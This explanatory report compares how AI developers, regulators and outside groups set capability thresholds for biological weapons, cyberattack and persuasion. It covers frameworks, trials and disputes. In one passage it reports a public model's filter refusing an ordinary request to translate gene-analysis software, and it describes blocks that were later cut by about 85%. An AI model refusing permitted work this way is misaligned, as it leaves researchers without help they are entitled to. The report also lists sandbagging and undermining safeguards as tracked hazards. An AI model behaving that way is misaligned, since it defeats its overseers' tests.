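# Who defines dangerous AI capabilities: disputes over cyber, biological and persuasion thresholds

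## What a capability threshold is and who writes one

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI model counts as dangerous and its developer must take further action. A typical threshold requires a developer to add protections before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Most thresholds appear in a safety framework, a policy in which a developer states which abilities it will watch for and what it will do when a model has them. Governments, standards bodies and campaign groups also write thresholds, and they do not all set them at the same level. Two developers can therefore get similar results from similar models and reach opposite conclusions. Developers also tend to test for the abilities their thresholds cover, so a hazard without a threshold may get little testing.

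### How a safety framework works

Setting a capability threshold starts with choosing a hazard category, a kind of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattack. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a harm closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new (impossible to bring about with the tools of, for example, 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list because the risk did not meet these criteria.

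Within each category, the developer writes a threat model that describes who would do the harm, how, and with what result. The developer then derives the threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, defines a threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to lead to severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

Developers then run evaluations, which test what the model can do. OpenAI uses two kinds. Automated tests are practical to run on every new model, and each has a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and include laboratory studies and probing by experts. Both are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses a request. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people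 keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. Google DeepMind adds a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" a little below the real one, so that a model does not cross the real one unnoticed between rounds of testing.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, with test scores as evidence but not the deciding factor. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, which can be filters on requests, limits on who gets access, or tighter security for the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run an unprotected copy. OpenAI has two levels in each category. At "High", safeguards must be in place before release. At "Critical", they must be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

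Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows these steps for a single model. Its chapters on weapons, cyberattack and manipulation each present threat models, an assessment against the threshold, outside testing and a conclusion, in that order.

### The six choices inside a threshold

Anyone who writes a threshold has to choose which harm it covers, which kind of user to consider, what baseline to compare the model with, how severe the outcome must be, what standard of proof to apply, and who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

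A capability threshold usually pairs a harm with a type of user. For biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for remaking a known pathogen and inventing a new one. The first concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science education, and the second concerns well-funded teams.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it, so measuring it requires a baseline that defines what "without it" means. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three fix the baseline in the past, which helps catch gradual increases in capability. If the baseline included the latest models, each new model might be only slightly more helpful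 than the last, and capabilities could grow through many small steps without any model crossing the threshold.

Companies do consider rival models later, when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and finds no meaningful increase in overall risk. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on such a comparison needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members. A model can therefore be dangerous by the standards of 2021 and still be released with weaker safeguards because of what competitors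 sell today.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind uses the word "severe" without a number, and in April 2026 it added a lower tier for weapons attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". A high threshold keeps attention on the worst cases, but it leaves out frequent, individually smaller harms, which OpenAI says it handles through other policies.

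OpenAI's statements about Astra, a model it tested in the summer of 2026, illustrate two standards of proof. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it said it now believed Astra met the threshold. Under the first standard, a developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold without proof that it has, which the field calls precautionary classification. The choice of standard matters most when the tests are poor, because weak tests lead to more safeguards under a "cannot rule out" standard and fewer if the developer waits for proof.

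All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, a staff advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin and criticized the company's reliance on internal judgment. That seems fair, as the section is one paragraph long.

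Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report. One of them concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic decided that this threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It argued that there would then be no strong reason to expect further acceleration. The argument is defensible, but it comes from the company that the threshold is supposed to constrain.

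### A worked example

A hypothetical threshold might be "The model makes a novice much more likely to produce a known pathogen than a search engine would." The natural test is a randomized trial. Researchers recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them a search engine and the other half both a search engine and the model, and have everyone attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. Suppose that 5% of the search group finish and 20% of the model group do. About 75 people in each group are enough to detect that difference by the usual statistical conventions, which are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

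If the threshold were about experts instead of novices, the trial would no longer be useful, because trained specialists would probably finish the tasks with or without the model. The test would need problems that specialists get stuck on, and there are too few specialists to fill a large trial. Researchers might instead have a handful of them work with the model for some weeks and ask other experts to grade the results without knowing who had help. This would produce expert opinion rather than a reliable percentage, so whether a model meets the threshold would depend much more on the standard of proof.

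Finally, the baseline in the novice example could be other public models instead of a search engine. If 18% of a comparison group using the best rival model finished, the new model's advantage would shrink from 15 percentage points to 2, and a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Few organizations could run a trial that large, so most would probably compare the two models' scores on automated tests and repeat the comparison whenever a competitor released something better. Changing the baseline therefore moves the new model from over the line to under it, even though the model is the same and a novice who has it is still four times as likely to succeed as one with a search engine.

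### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Some rules instead use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. California's law on frontier AI uses a figure ten times higher. A developer can work out the number of operations before training starts, which leaves little room for argument. But compute is a crude proxy for capability, because it does not indicate which harm to worry about, and developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations as training methods improve. A compute threshold is mainly useful for identifying which models deserve closer attention.

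A risk threshold applies to the expected harm itself. In simplified form:

expected deaths per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. A model that raises every group's chance to 1 in 100 raises the toll to 1,000. A capability threshold concerns only that change in the chance of success, whereas a risk threshold concerns the expected toll, so safeguards can bring a model back under it. If filters keep nine of the ten groups from getting any help from the model, the toll falls to (9 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01) × 10,000 = 190 deaths a year, although the model is as capable as before.

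Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody has good estimates of how many groups would try to cause harm or how often they would succeed, whereas a developer can at least test what a model can do. The company frameworks mix the two approaches. Crossing a capability threshold triggers scrutiny, which ends when the company judges the remaining risk "acceptable" (Google DeepMind) or "sufficiently" minimized (OpenAI). Neither company states what probability of disaster it would allow.

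### Where the frameworks came from and which are in force

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind was third, with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) on May 17, 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and largely let each company choose its own thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

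The three most prominent frameworks have changed several times since. These are the versions for December 2026:

| Company | Version and date | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: nuclear and radiological; long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards |
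| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); machine-learning research and misalignment |

Only chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research are on all three lists. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

OpenAI's entry is the least settled. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the company's framework was on the way. In late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. Version 2 appears to remain in force, since no successor seems to have come out by early December. OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance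 Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in version 2.

Anthropic's current version is weaker than its predecessors in one respect, because it no longer commits the company to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors do. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

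### The parties and their powers

Developers have the most direct power because they have a model before anyone else does, run most of the tests, and normally decide whether to release it.

Security agencies have information that developers lack. OpenAI gave this as one reason for moving nuclear weapons to its research list, since nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. In the United States, the National Security Agency also sets its own threshold, designating "covered frontier models" for their cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

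Standards bodies write shared definitions and measurement methods, which companies can usually ignore until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. Legislators and regulators can impose duties and penalties, but a legal definition does not necessarily replace a company's own. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses California's legal definition in a separate document.

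Outside groups rely on argument, publicity and whatever access developers grant them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out a complete framework for a hypothetical developer, which real developers may copy but don't have to. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organizations would carry out assessments on site. Anthropic guarantees an outside review of its risk reports only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's policy gives them no power to block a release.

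## Biological weapons: help for novices or help for experts

AI companies agree more about biological weapons than about most other hazards. Most of their thresholds are based on the same worry, that a model could give an amateur the skills of a trained scientist. The companies disagree about whether to watch for help to experts as well, what to compare the model with, and how sure a company must be before it acts. Several companies have acted since 2025 without being sure.

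### The wording of the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) comes closest to a common definition. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared those six companies' thresholds in May 2025. With slight variations, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

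The table compares this definition with the thresholds of the three most prominent developers. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 2.0 of its framework, which was in force in May 2025. The company has since revised the framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | Other available resources |
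| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody (the model runs the equipment itself) | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without a human | None stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | None stated |
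| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Cause a mass-casualty event with CBRN weapons | A world without generative AI (current framework) |

Help for novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while help for experts could make the worst possible attack more harmful. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of novices. Microsoft's lowest tier covers help for a PhD-level expert who wants to make a known weapon, which Anthropic and OpenAI both leave out.

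The companies also differ in which weapons they group with biological ones. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered all CBRN weapons, as Google DeepMind's still do, but Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also uses a separate classifier to screen conversations for questions about nuclear weapons. A broad category can hide thin testing for some of the weapons in it. All five automated evaluations that Anthropic ran on one of its strongest models in September 2026 concerned biology, and for chemistry it relied on the judgment of human experts.

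Baselines vary even more. Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available at the time, so its baseline moves forward each year. The Forum noted that a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes, but left the question open. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for known weapons compared the model with the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Anthropic has since dropped those details from the threshold, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what "significantly help" means.

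Every company uses that word or a near equivalent such as "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum conceded that nobody had defined it. The Forum also warned that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. On that reading, a company that classifies a model as over the threshold is not claiming that the model can produce a weapon.

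### Three precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, ten days after the Forum's brief, and for the first time applied the safeguards tied to its novice threshold. It could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model did. Part of the evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial tested only written plans, so it did not show whether the participants could have carried them out.

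OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its evidence came from question sets about laboratory problems and from outside biosecurity experts.

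In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer before answering, had enough knowledge of CBRN weapons to reach the company's early-warning "alert threshold". Google did not conclude that the model had reached the capability threshold itself.

All three companies had models that did well on tests of knowledge, but none had shown that a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. As a precaution, Anthropic and OpenAI classified their models as if novices could, while Google's system, which has two thresholds, allowed an intermediate classification. A precautionary classification is hard to refute because the company never said the model was dangerous. Settling the question would require measuring directly how much the models help novices.

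### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, the researchers ran a randomized trial in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of such work. They assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. These models included Opus 4, which Anthropic had just given a precautionary risk classification.

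Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

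The trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure, which was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results were more favorable to the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They pooled the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this estimate deserves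 less weight than the main result.

The small number of finishers is the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Two companies could read the data correctly and still act differently, depending on the standard of proof they require. In the main result, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose both companies set their threshold at a doubling of a novice's chance of success. A company that acts only on proof of uplift would do nothing, because the range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. A company that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would add safeguards,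 because the range includes that too.

A larger trial could settle the matter. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group by the usual statistical conventions, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. But if the threshold were a fivefold improvement, their result would be fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not reach it with users like those in the trial.

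The trial also helps explain why models that beat experts on written tests did so little for beginners. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice such errors or ask the right follow-up question. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

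Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face more obstacles than their participants did. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved a great deal since. The researchers caution against treating their figures as a worst case.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

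By 2026 Anthropic routinely applied its safeguards against helping novices to its strongest models, and the difficult decisions were about help for experts. It had added a threshold for this in March 2025, covering models that could substantially assist moderately resourced state programs. A model could meet the threshold by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or lowering technical barriers.

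On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold. A model now crosses it only if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the team must be able to get all the way from design to deployment. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of such specialists. It said it made the change to track the threat more closely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only the replacement of scarce expertise and excludes other ways a model could help.

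The timing gives this objection some support. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks after the change. In the model's system card, the document a developer publishes to report a model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which comes close to what the 2025 wording described. Seven weeks before the revision, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview had already attached "substantial uncertainty" to the company's view that the risk from novel weapons was low.

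Anthropic gave the fullest account of its evidence in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the score for matching a world-leading specialist.

In a separate, less reassuring exercise, Anthropic and a partner organization paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. In this case at least, the model largely closed the gap between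 a general biologist and a specialist, which is close to what the revised threshold covers. However, the exercise had only five teams, and protecting a crop is a different problem from making a weapon.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell below the novel-weapons threshold because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three weeks later, the company released Claude Opus 5.5, which it assessed mostly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as over the threshold for known weapons, again as a precaution, saying it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes.

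In its most recent decision, Anthropic again judged that its model, this time Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages describing two research exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

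Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but doubted the method. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold, without having said what score would be. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump at some point, perhaps because someone finds a way around the models' usual failures, and is not convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance. The criticism seems right, because Anthropic's case rests heavily on a list of the model's weaknesses, which gives little warning of how quickly the next model, or a cleverer user, might overcome them.

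Anthropic has also used different standards of proof for its two thresholds. It classified Opus 4 as over the novice threshold because it could not rule this out, but classified Mythos 5 as under the expert threshold when the judgment was unclear. This matters less in practice than it seems, because Anthropic put broader biology safeguards on the public version of Mythos 5 anyway. If a model did cross the expert threshold, Anthropic's policy would also commit the company to identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and sharing them with policymakers. The policy recommends much stronger protection against theft of such a model's weights, but Anthropic does not promise to provide this on its own.

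### Objections to the tests and to the safeguards

Some specialists think the companies' tests are too easy or too remote from real laboratory work. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Models passed the expert level on that test some time ago, so it can no longer be used to tell a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that written tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner, and they want companies to check such results in physical laboratories. Anthropic shares some of these doubts and plans to retire one of its automated tests because it is increasingly unsure that a good score means the resulting design would work.

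*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September decision, focused on the novel-weapons threshold. One of its points is that the public evidence depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

The companies say no single test is decisive. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, and Anthropic uses expert panels and team exercises alongside its automated tests. But combining weak tests helps only if they fail for different reasons, and several of Anthropic's tests depend on experts' impressions of how useful the model was. Larger trials would provide better evidence, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months later, while Anthropic released three major models between September 1 and November 9, 2026. A full trial for every model is unrealistic at that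 pace, but occasional large trials could still show how far the quicker tests can be trusted.

Others think the companies are too cautious, and there is evidence for this view. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, and the Forum accepts that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. However, the most vocal complaints have come from scientists who object to the safeguards and say less about the thresholds.

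Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters for vetted organizations. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Rob Patro (2026) described asking Fable to help translate a widely used program for measuring gene activity into another programming language. Fable's filter immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to pass it to an older model, which had handled similar work for Patro.

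Anthropic partly gave way in August 2026, cutting the number of blocks on biology requests by about 85% while still barring sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic came to see most of the original blocks as unnecessary. Researchers with a legitimate need can also apply for Mythos through a verification program, which Anthropic said it had recently expanded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

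In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic defended the remaining restrictions, arguing that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this resemblance to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

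This defense depends on which user the company has in mind. A novice is likely to ask for things that a narrow filter can recognize. An expert's requests look like normal science, so a filter meant to stop experts will also stop many scientists. Anthropic has therefore placed much of the burden of the expert threshold on researchers while maintaining that its models have not crossed it. That is a reasonable way to handle an unclear judgment, but it means scientists can infer little from the formal classification about how they will be able to use the model.

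Secrecy makes all these disputes harder to settle. Companies publish their thresholds and general descriptions of their tests, but not a detailed list of the biological abilities that worry them most, since such a list could guide an attacker. The Forum's public version has only broad headings, such as help with acquiring materials or solving problems in a protocol. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports, and its promise to share the most worrying routes to a weapon covers policymakers but not the public. Companies have good reason to withhold these details, but that reason does not apply to everything critics want to know. Anthropic could say what feasibility score would cross its threshold, as Mowshowitz asks, without describing any weapon.

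## Persuasion: dropped by one developer, added by another, required in Europe

The leading developers all have thresholds for biological weapons, but they disagree about whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Between those two changes, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires companies that sign it to assess the same risk. The parties disagree about what counts as severe harm, and about whether a capability threshold can help against harm that builds up slowly, more than they disagree about how persuasive the models are.

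### OpenAI's original scale

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four hazard categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders. OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce any content up to its own level of ability with almost none.

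| Level | As persuasive as | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a talk with a random person | Help for biased journalism, voter-turnout campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nobody: the model can get nearly everyone to "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

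OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated Critical. But the company called its levels speculative and did not define "country-wide change agent".

OpenAI reported the ratings in its system cards. In the GPT-4o card, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, so the model came closest to the limit on persuasion. Later cards described several persuasion tests. In one, human raters compared a model's arguments with those posted by people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another, the model tried to persuade a second model to give it money.

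### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI gave two reasons in April 2025 for dropping persuasion. The revised framework covers only severe harm, and persuasion did not fit the criteria. Many of the problems also needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

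One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who was more neutral, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society, regulators and its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical or biological weapon.

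OpenAI did not explain which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but severity is the clearest candidate. A manipulated election need not kill anyone or cost a measurable sum, so a definition based on deaths and dollars excludes it however persuasive the model is. Persuasion also doesn't fit well with the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back, although countries rarely rerun elections. It fits the novelty criterion better, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same scale or cost, and the company originally worried about cheap mass persuasion. The removal therefore follows fairly well from the new criteria, but OpenAI did not argue that models had turned out to be less persuasive than it had feared.

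Leaving persuasion off OpenAI's second list is harder to justify. The company created "research categories" for capabilities that fail its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it promised to work on threat models and tests for them. It put nuclear weapons on that list but not persuasion, even though the list exists partly to address poor measurement. The list does mention two parts of OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category: social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), under long-range autonomy, and deception, under the undermining of safeguards.

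The argument for usage rules and monitoring is partly right, because monitoring can find real influence campaigns, whereas a test before release can only estimate what one might achieve. But a company can monitor only the models it runs itself, not stolen models or those whose weights it has published, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025. Rules against political manipulation also apply equally to weak and strong models, so they give no warning that a new model is much more persuasive than the last. A capability threshold could provide that warning, so having usage rules is not much of a reason to drop it.

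### The definitions that followed

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's persuasion threshold on September 22, 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and this would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

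Google DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm rather than by comparison with human persuaders. This makes it partly a risk threshold, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach. The company recommended only modest protection for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, partly because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible reflects a similar view of slow harms, but OpenAI treated slowness as a reason not to have a threshold, whereas Google DeepMind treated it only as a reason to avoid costly security.

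The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must also set their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for how much of each risk is acceptable.

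The AI Act, the law behind the Code, separately bans certain manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to particular uses of AI and does not require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is.

Anthropic has never adopted a persuasion threshold. In its May 2025 policy, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company recognized the potential risk but, after consulting experts, called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". The current version also omits it. Unlike OpenAI's argument about severity, this reason could stop applying as research improves. Of the eight companies the institute compared, only Google DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation, and three Chinese developers had no published framework.

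### Why the line is hard to draw

Building a biological weapon is illegal and an attack with one is recognizable, whereas persuasion is usually legal, and advertisers, campaigners and doctors all practice it. Most definitions are therefore meant to separate acceptable methods of persuasion from unacceptable ones. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push the person into a harmful choice.

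*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The paper treats manipulation as harmful in itself and calls this process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. Google's threshold concerns outcomes, so a model that manipulates constantly but unsuccessfully would not reach it.

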